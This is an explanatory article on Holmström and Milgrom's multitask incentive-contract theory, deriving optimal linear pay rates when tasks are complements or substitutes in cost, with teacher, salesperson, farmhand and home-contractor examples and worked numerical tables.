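# Complementary tasks in incentive contracts: Holmström and Milgrom's multitask result and how to use it

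## Why paying for one measure affects the rest of the job

An incentive contract ties part of a worker's pay to a measure of results, such as units made, sales booked or test scores. Economists model it as a relationship between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does the work and chooses how much effort to put into each task. Most jobs have several parts, and the available measures usually cover only some of them, so paying for the measured part can change how the agent treats the rest. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that the best strength for such an incentive depends on whether effort on the measured task makes the agent's other tasks easier or harder.

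The best-known example in Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) comes from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and to care more about how their students did. Opponents expected teachers to drop the things no standardized test captures, such as encouraging curiosity or improving students' speech and writing, and to spend the time on the basic skills that the tests cover. The opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better.

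The supporters were reasoning as if a teacher had one task, while the opponents had in mind two tasks that compete for the same hours. But it may be easier to teach students to think once they have a firm grip of the basics, and then paying for scores might help with both tasks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences used the same teacher example to explain the theory to the public in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), the year Holmström and Oliver Hart shared the economics prize for their work on contracts.

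### Effort and risk with a single task

The simplest case is an agent with only one task, such as a teacher who only has to raise test scores. The agent's effort, e, is hours, attention or anything else that the agent would rather not supply without limit. The principal cannot see e, only a measure x = e + ε, where ε is luck and measurement error, with mean zero and variance σ². The cost function c(e) is the money value of what effort costs the agent. Its slope c′ is the marginal cost, or the cost of one more unit of effort, and c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises as effort increases.

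A linear contract pays a fixed wage β plus α for each unit of the measure:

pay = β + αx

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) finds the best value of the pay rate α in a few steps.

One more unit of effort adds α to the agent's expected pay and costs the agent c′(e), so the agent adds effort until c′(e) = α. The fixed wage does not affect this choice, because the agent receives it regardless of effort.

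The agent also faces risk, because pay moves with the error ε and the agent's income therefore has a variance of α²σ². A risk-averse agent values an uncertain income at less than its average, and the difference is called the risk premium. If the agent's risk aversion is a constant r at every level of income (exponential utility) and the error follows a normal distribution, the premium is exactly ½rα²σ², so doubling the pay rate α quadruples it. The principal bears the premium, because an agent who can work elsewhere will not sign unless the contract makes up for the risk.

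Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal. Adding up what the two sides get, the wage cancels out and the joint surplus is

e − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

The principal does best by choosing α to make this sum as large as possible and then using β to divide it. Consider a small increase in α. Effort rises by 1/c″ for each unit of increase, which follows from c′(e) = α. Each extra unit of effort is worth 1 and costs the agent α, so the gain is (1 − α)/c″. Against that, the risk premium rises by rασ². The best rate is the one at which gain and loss are equal:

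α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

If rσ² = 1 and the cost of effort is ½e², so that c″ = 1, the formula gives α = 0.5. The agent supplies 0.5 units of effort at a cost of 0.125, the risk premium is another 0.125, and the surplus is 0.25. Paying the full value, α = 1, would double the effort, but the cost of effort and the risk premium would each rise to 0.5, leaving zero surplus, the same as with no incentive at all. With a perfect measure there would be no risk premium, a rate of 1 would be right, and the surplus would be 0.5, twice what it is with the noisy measure.

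A noisier measure or a more cautious agent lowers the best rate, which falls to one third when rσ² = 2. A flatter marginal cost raises it. If c″ is 0.5 and rσ² is back at 1, the best rate is two thirds, because the agent responds more to each increase in pay and the principal gets more effort for the same added risk. A second task can change how much the agent responds.

### Why pay can be a straight line

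The formula assumes that pay rises linearly with the measure, which earlier theory did not recommend. James Mirrlees had studied the same set-up, with normal errors and one choice of effort, and considered a contract in which the principal pays a fixed sum unless the result falls below a very low cut-off, and then punishes the agent severely. He found that by lowering the cut-off and making the punishment harsher, the principal can get as close as desired to the outcome with no incentive problem. This works because, with normal errors, an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of slacking.

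Nobody pays people this way, and piece rates are common. In *Bengt Holmström*, an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, Holmström recalls taking this puzzle to Milgrom soon after arriving at Yale. In one intense session they sketched a simple model based on the idea that linear contracts give robust incentives. They wanted to explain piece rates and did not expect the model to lead them to jobs with many tasks.

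*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) explains why the best contract can be linear. In Mirrlees's problem, the agent makes a single choice, while the principal can fine-tune pay for every possible result. In the 1987 model, as Holmström retells it in the lecture, the agent makes a new choice of effort in each period, knowing total sales so far, and then sells either one unit or none. Because the agent's risk aversion is constant, money already earned does not change the next decision. The best contract is therefore the same in every period, a base payment plus a fixed reward for a sale. Total pay is then a constant plus the reward times the number of sales, so it is linear in sales.

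If the periods become very short, the total follows a normal distribution and the agent works at a steady pace. The answer is then the same as in the one-shot model with the principal restricted to linear pay. Assuming a single choice of effort and assuming a linear contract offset each other exactly, although each looks crude separately. The result holds only under certain conditions. In their 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom thought it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results build up from persistent effort, and they admitted applying it more widely because it is easy to work with.

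One objection to linear contracts is that real contracts often have thresholds and bonuses. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013), in *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, cite a 1998 survey of Fortune 500 companies in which 95% used sales pay plans with a quota. Holmström himself notes that executive bonuses often rise linearly only between a floor and a cap. Some theory also supports the objection. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) derives contracts made of several straight pieces, under broad conditions, for the standard problem with a risk-averse agent. In a worked example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the best linear contract earns the principal 3, while the best nonlinear one earns 3.5.

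Holmström replies that agents can game a bonus. Suppose a salesperson gets one for reaching a monthly target. If the target has already been met, or is out of reach with a few days left, the salesperson gains by holding back orders to get a head start on next month. Under a straight commission, each sale earns the same amount regardless of earlier sales, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying it. A bonus that looks better in theory may therefore lose its advantage once the agent can see the running total and adjust.

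Kishore and his co-authors persuaded a pharmaceutical company in an emerging market to replace its quarterly lump-sum bonus with a commission, and followed 458 sales territories over three years. To keep the plans comparable, they set the terms so that a sales group reaching its old quota would earn the same as before. Sales productivity rose by about 24%, and salespeople shifted fewer orders between periods. This is good evidence for Holmström's point about gaming, although it comes from a before-and-after comparison at one firm. The new plan also kept a lower quota and paid commission only on sales above it, so pay did not rise in a straight line from the first sale.

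Another defence of linear pay does not depend on timing. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of two research traditions, describes a 2015 theorem by Gabriel Carroll about a principal who knows only some of the actions available to the agent. If the agent receives a share α of output, the principal's return is always (1 − α)/α times the agent's. Any unforeseen action that pays the agent well must therefore also pay the principal well, which is why a linear contract gives the best guaranteed result. Researchers in the rival tradition, active systems theory, came to the opposite conclusion about linear pay, but in models where the principal knows the agent's cost function and can do better by compensating costs directly. Few employers know that function, so linear pay seems a reasonable working assumption for the ordinary job.

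### What a second task adds

The pharmaceutical firm's commission also had a drawback. The salespeople visited both pharmacies and doctors' offices. At a pharmacy, they could persuade the owner to stock more of the firm's drugs, and the resulting sale counted towards their pay. At a doctor's office, they explained the drugs and left samples, which built loyalty to the brand but brought no immediate sale. Kishore and colleagues found that the commission led to more neglect of tasks outside the pay formula. Once salespeople had met their quota, the old bonus plan was much better at getting them to do such work.

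Once a salesperson has met the quota, a bonus plan pays nothing for the next sale, so spending an hour with a doctor costs them no income. Under a commission plan, they give up the commission on the sales they could have made in that hour. In the one-task model, a higher α only increases the agent's effort and risk. With two tasks, α also affects how the agent divides their attention between them.

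Let e₁ be effort on the measured task and e₂ effort on the unmeasured one. The agent's cost is now C(e₁, e₂), and the value to the principal is B(e₁, e₂). On the measured task, the agent still works until the marginal cost equals α. The unmeasured task earns no pay, so the agent stops at the point where more effort would begin to be a burden. That point is above zero only if the agent is willing to do some of the work unpaid, as Holmström and Milgrom assume. A worker may enjoy the job up to some limit, and a teacher may want to teach students to think even if the contract doesn't reward it. Earlier models could ignore unpaid effort because it made no difference to the best contract, but with several tasks it can matter a great deal.

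The effect of a higher α on e₂ depends on how the two efforts interact in the cost function. The second derivative C₁₂ measures this interaction as the change in the marginal cost of one task when the agent does a little more of the other.

Tasks are *substitutes in cost* when C₁₂ is positive, so that more effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other. For a factory worker, producing output and maintaining the machine are substitutes if both draw on the same hours. A piece rate for output leads the worker to spend more of those hours on production, which raises the marginal cost of maintenance, so the machine is maintained less well.

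Tasks are *complements in cost* when C₁₂ is negative, meaning that more effort on one lowers the marginal cost of the other. For example, a farmhand who mends fences and watches the sheep passes the flock while walking the fence line, so checking the animals takes only a few more minutes. A farmer who pays by the length of fence repaired will probably get better-watched sheep too, without measuring anything about them.

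Tasks are *complements in value* when more of one makes the other worth more to the principal, regardless of how much effort they take the agent. In a home renovation, for example, the homeowner wants the work finished on time but also wants care, courtesy and sensible advice, which are hard to write into a contract. Holmström and Milgrom model this case with the extreme assumption that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if these unmeasured qualities are missing altogether, however punctual the builder is.

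Tasks can be complements in value to the principal and still be substitutes in cost to the agent. The homeowner values punctuality more when the work is careful, but the hours the builder spends on finishing early are taken from careful work. A bonus for finishing early would draw effort away from the care that makes an early finish worth having. The builder responds to the pay and to their own costs, not to how much the homeowner would enjoy having both, so the interaction in Holmström and Milgrom's pay formula is the one in the agent's costs.

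The argument about test-based pay for teachers also depends on C₁₂. If an hour of preparing for tests leaves the teacher with less time and energy for teaching students to think, C₁₂ is positive and opponents of test-based pay have a strong case. If a class that reads and calculates well is easier to teach to think, C₁₂ may be negative, in which case rewarding test scores also encourages the unmeasured teaching. Either way, the school can influence work it cannot measure by changing the rate it pays for work it can.

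## How one task changes the cost of another, and what that does to the best pay rate

How much a school should pay for test scores depends on how strongly the scores and the unmeasured teaching respond to that pay, what each is worth to the school, and how much risk the teacher bears. Holmström and Milgrom combine these factors in equation (7) of their 1991 paper, for an agent with one measured task and one unmeasured task.

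### How the agent responds to a higher rate

Pay is again β + αx, with x = e₁ + ε, so effort on the second task has no effect on the measure. If C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of the two efforts, the agent stops adding effort where

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

In the MIT lecture slides *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, Acemoglu (2024) states that an agent will do some unpaid work only if the marginal cost of the unmeasured task is negative when the agent is doing none of it. The agent then prefers doing a little to doing none. If every unit of the unmeasured task is a burden, however much of the measured task the agent does, no pay rate on the measured task will get the agent to do any unmeasured work.

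Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides* for another MIT course, describes a willing worker's cost of effort as U-shaped, falling until the person reaches the amount of work they would choose freely and rising after that. He also complains that too many papers dismiss incentive models for assuming that people dislike working. A principal who wants more work than the agent would freely do faces the same problem at the margin whether or not the agent likes doing some work.

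When the tasks are complements in cost, doing the measured task can also make a worker more willing to do the unmeasured one. A farmhand who might not make a special trip to check the sheep may be happy to look them over while out mending the fence.

Now suppose that the principal raises α just enough for the agent to do one more small unit of the measured task. This changes the marginal cost of the unmeasured task by C₁₂, so C₂ is no longer zero. The agent brings it back to zero by adjusting e₂, and each unit of e₂ moves C₂ by C₂₂. The unmeasured task therefore changes by

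−C₁₂/C₂₂ for each extra unit of the measured task

When C₂₂ is 1, the agent does half a unit more of the unmeasured task for each extra unit of the measured task if C₁₂ is −0.5, and half a unit less if C₁₂ is +0.5. When C₂₂ is 2, the change is only a quarter of a unit, because the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises twice as fast.

The adjustment also affects the measured task. One more unit of e₁ raises its own marginal cost by C₁₁. At the same time, the change of −C₁₂/C₂₂ in the unmeasured task alters the marginal cost of the measured one by C₁₂ times that amount, or −C₁₂²/C₂₂. Adding the two gives the adjusted cost slope:

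S = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂

When α rises, the agent adds measured effort until its marginal cost equals the new rate, so e₁ rises by 1/S for each unit increase in α. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the cost function is strictly convex, which guarantees that S is positive. A higher rate therefore always increases effort on the measured task, and the sign of C₁₂ affects only the direction in which effort on the other task changes.

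### Finding the best rate

As in the one-task case, the principal wants the largest joint surplus, which is now

B(e₁, e₂) − C(e₁, e₂) − ½rα²σ²

Let B₁ and B₂ be the marginal values of the two tasks to the principal. An extra unit of the measured task is worth B₁ and costs the agent α, a net gain of B₁ − α. It also changes the unmeasured task by −C₁₂/C₂₂, and each unit of that change is worth the full B₂, because the agent is at the point where slightly more or less of the unmeasured task costs nothing. Since e₁ rises by 1/S for each unit of increase in α, the gain from a slightly higher rate is

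(B₁ − α − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂)/S

Against this, the risk premium rises by rασ². At the best rate the two are equal, which gives equation (7):

**α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²S)**

When C₁₂ is zero, this becomes B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), the one-task formula with the value of a unit of effort written as B₁ instead of 1. Holmström and Milgrom derive the same equation from a formula for any number of tasks by treating the second task's measurement error as infinite.

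The marginal values and second derivatives in equation (7) are those at the efforts the agent chooses. If the cost is quadratic and the value is linear in effort, they are constants and the equation gives the best rate directly. If they vary with effort, they depend on the rate itself, so the equation is only a condition the best rate must satisfy.

The interaction between the tasks appears in both the numerator and the denominator of equation (7). It has a different effect in each place, and the two effects work in opposite directions when the tasks are substitutes.

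### Why freedom to adjust makes the measured task cheaper

C₁₂ appears only as a square in the denominator, so complements and substitutes of equal strength reduce S by the same amount. For example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ could both be 1 and C₁₂ either −0.5 or +0.5, with each effort counted from the level the agent would supply for a fixed wage. Raising effort on the measured task by one unit then costs the agent 0.5 if effort on the unmeasured task has to stay where it was, and 0.375 if the agent is free to adjust it.

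The free agent does half a unit more of the unmeasured task when the tasks are complements, which makes the measured work easier, and half a unit less when they are substitutes, which frees time or energy for the measured work. Either change saves the agent 0.125.

To get that one unit, the principal must offer a rate of 1 if the unmeasured task is fixed, but only 0.75 if the agent can adjust it. With rσ² = 1, the lower rate also reduces the risk premium from 0.5 to about 0.28. When S is lower, each increase in the pay rate draws more effort for the risk it adds, just as it did when marginal cost was flatter in the one-task case.

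Economists call the general idea the LeChatelier principle. In the form Paul Samuelson brought into economics, demand for a good responds more to its price in the long run, when buyers have had time to adjust everything else, than in the short run. Milgrom and Roberts's *The LeChatelier Principle* (1996) extended it to large price changes and to many problems outside demand theory. Here the "price" is the pay rate, and the other thing to adjust is the unmeasured task.

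This effect occurs whether or not the principal likes the adjustment. A teacher who drops class discussion to prepare students for a test responds strongly to test-based pay, and so does one who finds that discussion raises test scores. A school that looked only at scores could not tell the two teachers apart.

### What happens to the unmeasured task

The two teachers differ in the numerator of equation (7), B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. This is the value to the principal of one more unit of the measured task, including the resulting change in the unmeasured task. That change is a gain if the tasks are complements, but if they are substitutes it is a loss that the principal should subtract from B₁.

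The table below gives the best contract for three values of C₁₂, with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = B₁ = B₂ = rσ² = 1. Changes are relative to a fixed wage.

| | Complements (C₁₂ = −0.5) | Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | Substitutes (C₁₂ = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pay rate α | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.286 |
| Change in measured task | +1.143 | +0.5 | +0.381 |
| Change in unmeasured task | +0.571 | 0 | −0.190 |
| Added value to the principal | 1.714 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
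| Added cost of effort | 0.490 | 0.125 | 0.054 |
| Risk premium | 0.367 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Rise in surplus | 0.857 | 0.25 | 0.095 |

The best pay rate for complements is three times the best rate for substitutes, and the rise in surplus is nine times as large. The agent's dislike of work, the agent's dislike of risk and the noise in the measure are the same in all three columns.

If the principal placed no value on the unmeasured task, the numerator would always be 1. Because S is 0.75 for both complements and substitutes, the best rate for both would be 1/1.75, or 0.571, a little above the 0.5 for independent tasks. That difference comes entirely from the agent's freedom to adjust. Counting the unmeasured task then multiplies the rate by 1.5 for complements, giving 0.857, and by 0.5 for substitutes, giving 0.286. In this example, counting the unmeasured task changes the best rate much more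 than the agent's freedom to adjust does.

The figures in the substitutes column hold only if the agent started with at least 0.190 units of the unmeasured task. An agent who started with less would reach zero before completing the adjustment, and equation (7) would no longer describe the agent's choice.

A principal who mistakes substitutes for complements can end up worse off than with a fixed wage. Suppose the principal sets a pay rate of 0.857, the best rate for complements, when the tasks are substitutes. The agent raises the measured task by 1.143 units and cuts the unmeasured one by 0.571. This adds only 0.571 in value, while the effort and the risk premium together cost 0.857, so the surplus is 0.286 lower than under a fixed wage. In this example, any rate above 0.571 is worse than no incentive. The opposite mistake, setting a rate of 0.286 when the tasks are complements, still raises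 the surplus by 0.476, though this is 0.381 less than the best rate would add.

The same ordering holds when the principal can measure both tasks. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, works out the case of two equally valuable tasks with equally noisy measures. With the numbers in the table, the best rate on each task is 0.667 for complements, 0.5 for independent tasks and 0.4 for substitutes. These rates differ less than those in the table because each task now has its own rate. When the principal can measure only one task, the rate on that task is the only way to influence both, so the interaction between them matters more.

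### When the best rate exceeds the value of the measured task

In the one-task model, the best pay rate lies between zero and the full value of a unit of effort. With a second task, the best rate can be negative or exceed that value.

When the tasks are complements, the best pay rate can exceed the value of the measured task to the principal. Suppose the measure is perfect, so σ² is zero and only the numerator of equation (7) matters. With the other numbers unchanged, the best rate for complements is 1.5, even though a unit of the measured task is worth only 1 to the principal. The extra 0.5 is the value of the half unit of unmeasured work that comes with each unit of measured work. A school in this position should pay more for a point on the test than the point itself is worth.

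Noise lowers the best pay rate, which in this example falls below 1 once rσ² exceeds two thirds. A more valuable unmeasured task raises the rate. If B₂ is 2 and rσ² is back at 1, the best rate is 1.143.

When the two tasks are substitutes, the best pay rate falls as the unmeasured task becomes more important to the principal. Acemoglu notes this decline and gives the example of a contractor who may sacrifice quality for speed. When the tasks are complements, the best rate rises instead, because paying for the measured task also encourages work on the unmeasured one.

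With substitutes and a perfect measure, the best rate is 0.5, well below the full value of 1. Holmström explains why in his Nobel lecture, using a firm that can count sales exactly but has only a noisy measure of its reputation. If the firm paid the full value of each sale, the last unit of selling effort would be worth exactly what it cost, so the firm would lose almost nothing by cutting the rate slightly. Its reputation would benefit because the employee would have more time to work on it. The argument is even stronger when the firm can't measure reputation at all, since cutting the rate on sales is then the only way to encourage that work through pay.

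Measuring one task perfectly is also a poor replacement for controlling both. If the principal in the example could dictate both efforts, surplus would rise by 2 with complements, 1 with independent tasks and 0.667 with substitutes. Paying for one perfectly measured task achieves three quarters of that gain with complements, half with independent tasks and a quarter with substitutes.

### When the best rate is zero or negative

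For substitutes, the loss on the unmeasured task can cancel the whole benefit of paying for the measured one. From equation (7), this happens when

B₁ ≤ B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

The agent gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. In the example this ratio is 0.5, so the best pay rate falls to zero when a unit of unmeasured work is worth twice as much as a unit of measured work. If it is worth three times as much, the formula gives a rate of −0.286.

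Neither r nor σ² appears in this condition, so a principal who finds that the best rate is zero cannot change that by buying a less noisy measure or hiring a less risk-averse agent. Suppose a school's tests are noisy and its teachers give up too much good teaching to prepare for them. More accurate tests would reduce the teachers' risk, but the school would still have no reason to pay for the scores.

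A negative rate would penalize good results on a task the principal values, and in many jobs it would fail. A teacher who earned less when scores went up, for example, could tell students to leave questions blank. Holmström and Milgrom point out that if the agent can always lower the measured result at no cost, a negative rate is useless and the principal's best option is a rate of zero. This is one reason an employer might ignore a perfectly reliable measure of something it wants.

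Substitutes do not always call for a lower rate. Holmström and Milgrom write that the rate falls when the tasks are substitutes, because a high rate draws the teacher away from teaching higher-order thinking. Their explanation covers the numerator of equation (7), but the effect on the denominator raises the rate. If the unmeasured task has little value, the principal loses little when the agent neglects it and still benefits from the agent's stronger response to pay.

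Comparing equation (7) with the rate for independent tasks gives the exact condition. Let α₀ be B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), the best rate if C₁₂ were zero. Substitutes raise the rate above α₀ when

B₂ < α₀rσ²C₁₂

With the numbers in the table, the cut-off is 0.25. If a unit of the unmeasured task is worth only 0.1, the best rate is 0.543, higher than the 0.5 for independent tasks. An example might be a salesperson who sells more by spending less time keeping paperwork tidy when the firm hardly uses it. With a perfect measure, there is no risk premium to save, so the cut-off is zero and the exception disappears.

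If the principal places some value on the unmeasured task, making the tasks stronger complements (a more negative C₁₂) always raises the best pay rate α, all else equal, because it increases the formula's numerator and reduces its denominator.

### Why complements in value are not enough

Equation (7) has a term for how the tasks interact in the agent's costs, but none for how they interact in value to the principal. So in this equation, a principal's need to have two tasks done together doesn't imply that paying for one of them will help.

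The interaction in value has an indirect effect because it changes the marginal values B₁ and B₂. We can see how large this effect is by adding 0.25e₁e₂ to the principal's value in the earlier example, still measuring both efforts from their unpaid levels, which makes the two tasks worth more together than separately.

When the principal values the two tasks more in combination, the effect on the best pay rate depends on how the tasks interact in cost. If they are complements in cost, the rate rises from 0.857 to 1.059, because pay increases effort on both. If their costs are independent, the rate stays at 0.5, because paying for the measured task doesn't change effort on the unmeasured one, so the principal gains nothing extra from the combination. If they are substitutes in cost, the rate falls from 0.286 to 0.24, because paying for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured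 one.

In this example, complementarity in value strengthens whatever effect the agent's costs already produce. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, a principal who sees that they are complements in value should therefore lower the pay rate on the measured task rather than raise it.

Holmström and Milgrom's result about home contractors is the extreme version. They ask why home renovation contracts seldom include a reward for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can badly disrupt the owner's life. Such a clause would be easy to write, and commercial construction contracts often have one.

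In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the contractor divides time between finishing promptly, which the owner can measure, and working carefully, which the owner cannot. The contractor's cost of effort depends only on the total time, not on how it is divided. The contractor is happy to work up to some total time T without extra pay. The owner values both kinds of work, but the job is worth nothing without some careful work.

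Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work T hours and has no preference about how to divide them. The owner can therefore ask for the best division and get it without paying a risk premium.

If the owner adds even a small reward for finishing early, the contractor can earn more, with no extra effort, by moving an hour from careful work to fast work. The same is true of each remaining hour of careful work, so the contractor ends up doing none, and the job is worthless to the owner.

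A penalty for finishing early does not help either. The contractor would spend no time on finishing promptly and would work fewer than T hours, all of them on careful work. The owner does better with a fixed wage, under which the contractor works T hours and divides them in the way that is best for the owner. That division is worth at least as much as T hours of careful work, which is worth more than fewer hours of it.

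The best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage. This is Proposition 1 of the 1991 paper, and it holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, and no matter how badly the owner wants the work done on time.

Suppose a contractor will gladly work 40 hours, and the job is worth $100 times the square root of e₁ × e₂, where e₁ is hours of prompt work and e₂ is hours of careful work. The two tasks are therefore strong complements in value. Under a fixed wage, the owner asks for 20 hours of each and gets a job worth $2,000. If the owner instead offers a reward of one dollar per hour of prompt work, the contractor puts at least 40 hours into finishing quickly and none into careful work, and the job is worth nothing.

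The result is this extreme because the tasks are perfect substitutes in cost. If they were imperfect substitutes, the contractor would keep some time for careful work, and a small reward for speed could be worthwhile. In the earlier quadratic example, with each task worth 1, raising C₁₂ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the best rate from 0.286 to 0.084. At that lower rate, the agent does 0.442 units more of the measured task and 0.398 less of the unmeasured one than under a fixed wage, and surplus is only 0.022 higher. As C₁₂ approaches 1, the best rate approaches zero. When the tasks are such close substitutes, an employer who pays a fixed wage gives up little surplus, even if the proposition does not hold exactly.

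Holmström and Milgrom mention another possible explanation for real building contracts in a footnote. Owners often change the design during a renovation, and each change could cancel a clause about the finishing date. Their own explanation for the difference between home and commercial work is that commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check quality. But a standardized project probably also needs fewer design changes, so the comparison does not show which explanation matters more.

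Their reading does fit a similar pattern in factories. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely, which limits how far workers can sacrifice it for speed.

A principal who can measure both tasks can also write the complementarity into the contract. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study tasks that are complements for the principal and substitutes for the agent. They find that the best pay scheme makes the agent view the tasks as complements by reserving large rewards for success on several dimensions at once. Such a scheme is usually nonlinear, and better results do not always bring higher pay.

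For the homeowner, this might be a bonus that the contractor receives only if the work finishes on time and passes an inspection. Working faster would then earn the contractor little without also taking care. But the owner would need an inspection that measures the qualities that matter, and Proposition 1 is about an owner who doesn't have one.

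## Jobs with many tasks and all-or-nothing choices

Equation (7) is for a job with two tasks, only one of which the principal can measure. Many jobs have more tasks than that, and several measures. Holmström and Milgrom give a general formula that sets all the pay rates together:

**α = (I + r[Cij]Σ)⁻¹B′**

### One pay rate for each measure

For a job with n tasks, each with its own measure, α in the formula is the list of n pay rates, and B′ is the list of what one more unit of each task is worth to the principal. The matrix [Cij] contains the second derivatives of the agent's cost, such as C₁₁ and C₁₂. The matrix Σ contains the variances of the measurement errors and, where errors move together, their covariances. The matrix I is the identity matrix, and the power −1 means that the principal must solve n equations at once.

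If the errors are unrelated, the equation for task i is

Bᵢ = αᵢ + r(Cᵢ₁σ₁²α₁ + Cᵢ₂σ₂²α₂ + … + Cᵢₙσₙ²αₙ)

The left side is the value of one more unit of task i. On the right, αᵢ is what that unit costs the agent, and the rest is the change in the risk premium. To get one more unit of task i while keeping every other task fixed, the principal must change each rate αⱼ by Cᵢⱼ, because the marginal cost of task j changes by that amount. Each unit added to αⱼ raises the risk premium by rσⱼ²αⱼ. If tasks i and j are complements in cost, Cᵢⱼ is negative, so the principal can lower αⱼ and reduce the risk premium.

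When no task affects the cost of another, the equations separate and each gives the one-task formula. Otherwise, the equation for each rate includes other rates. The table below shows the effect for two tasks, with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = B₁ = B₂ = rσ₁² = 1 and C₁₂ = −0.5 or +0.5. Only the noise in the second measure changes from row to row.

| Noise in second measure (rσ₂²) | Complements: α₁ | Complements: α₂ | Substitutes: α₁ | Substitutes: α₂ |
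|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.278 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| No usable measure | 0.857 | – | 0.286 | – |

The first task and its measure are the same in every row, yet the best rate for that task, α₁, varies a good deal. With complements, a noisier second measure raises α₁, because paying for the first task becomes the safer way to encourage the second. With substitutes, it lowers α₁, because direct rewards for the second task now do less to protect it. The last row is the case in equation (7). In the top row, where the second measure is perfect, the best rate for complements again exceeds the value of the work.

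The best rate for one task can depend on another task even when the two don't interact directly. Suppose the second of three tasks is a complement of both the first and the third (C₁₂ = C₂₃ = −0.5), the first and third are independent, and all the other parameters are 1. The best rates are then 0.714, 0.857 and 0.714. If the noise in the third measure rises from 1 to 4, the third rate falls to 0.299, while the second rises to 0.985 and the first to 0.746. An employer who reviewed one commission at a time would probably leave the first rate unchanged.

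Errors that move together have a similar effect. A salesperson's results on two products may both depend on the local economy, so a commission on each adds to the same risk. If the two tasks are independent in cost but their errors have a covariance of 0.5 (with r and both variances equal to 1), the best commission rates fall from 0.5 to 0.4. They fall by the same amount when the errors are unrelated and the tasks are substitutes with C₁₂ = 0.5.

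The general formula holds only if the agent puts some effort into every task. Holmström and Milgrom point out that getting the agent to start a task can have a fixed cost for the principal. If the first bit of effort has a marginal cost of 0.4, the principal must pay a rate of at least 0.4 to get any effort. With rσ² = 1, that means a risk premium of at least 0.08, however little work the agent then does. The agent's other tasks can raise or lower this fixed cost. The principal therefore also has to decide which tasks are worth paying for, and a formula based on small adjustments is not enough to make that choice.

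### Two actions that are cheaper together

Some tasks are all-or-nothing choices, such as whether a technician runs a safety check or skips it. Suppose a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the agent can take two actions, each at a cost of 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if the agent takes only one action and 0.8 if the agent takes both. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays the agent a share of its value if it did.

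| Actions taken | Chance of success | Cost to agent | Agent's gain at a share of 0.25 | Agent's gain at a share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The smallest share that induces the agent to act is the cost divided by the added chance of success. This is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for both actions together, and would be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 if only one action were available. At these shares the agent is indifferent and, by the usual convention, does what the principal prefers; in practice the principal would offer slightly more. The principal keeps 0.6 on average with both actions and 0.1 with the single action.

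The agent here does not mind risk, so the principal pays no risk premium. Incentives are still costly because the agent cannot be made to pay the principal, a constraint economists call limited liability. Without it, the principal could charge a fee up front and let the agent keep the whole prize.

The two actions don't affect each other's cost. They are complements because each adds more to the chance of success when the agent also takes the other. Equation (7) had no separate term for complementarity in value, but it matters here because the agent's pay depends on the actions' joint success. The test in both models is whether doing one task makes the other more worthwhile *to the agent*.

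### All of the tasks or none

Balmaceda (2014), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, extends this reasoning to any number of tasks. The tasks are alike, each costs c, and the principal pays a bonus if the whole project succeeds. When the tasks are complements, an agent in charge of all of them works hard on every one or on none. If the bonus makes one task worth doing, the next adds even more to the chance of success at the same cost, so the agent carries on to the end. The agent therefore only has to compare doing everything with doing nothing, and works if the bonus is at least

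cn / (p(all) − p(none))

where p is the chance of success. For the two actions above, this is again 0.25.

When tasks are substitutes, each further task adds less than the one before and so needs a larger bonus. Suppose either task alone gives a 0.6 chance of success and both give 0.8, still at a cost of 0.1 each. A share of one sixth induces the agent to do one task, and a share of 0.5 induces both. The principal keeps 0.5 with one task and 0.4 with both, and so chooses to induce only one, although the second would add 0.2 in value at a cost of 0.1.

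A principal can thus choose how many substitute tasks to pay for, but cannot get a single agent to do only some of a set of complementary tasks. Giving each task to a different worker would avoid this restriction, but the principal would pay more in total for the same work. Balmaceda finds that extra performance measures reduce what the principal has to pay but do not remove the restriction.

The result depends on the tasks being alike. Suppose action A alone gives a 0.4 chance of success and costs the agent 0.04, action B alone gives 0.1 and costs 0.2, and both together give 0.8. The actions are complements because 0.8 is more than 0.4 plus 0.1. But the agent takes A alone once the share reaches 0.1, and adds B only when it reaches 0.5. A useful, low-cost task can be worth doing alone even when adding a high-cost task would make it more useful.

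### When a small change stops all the work

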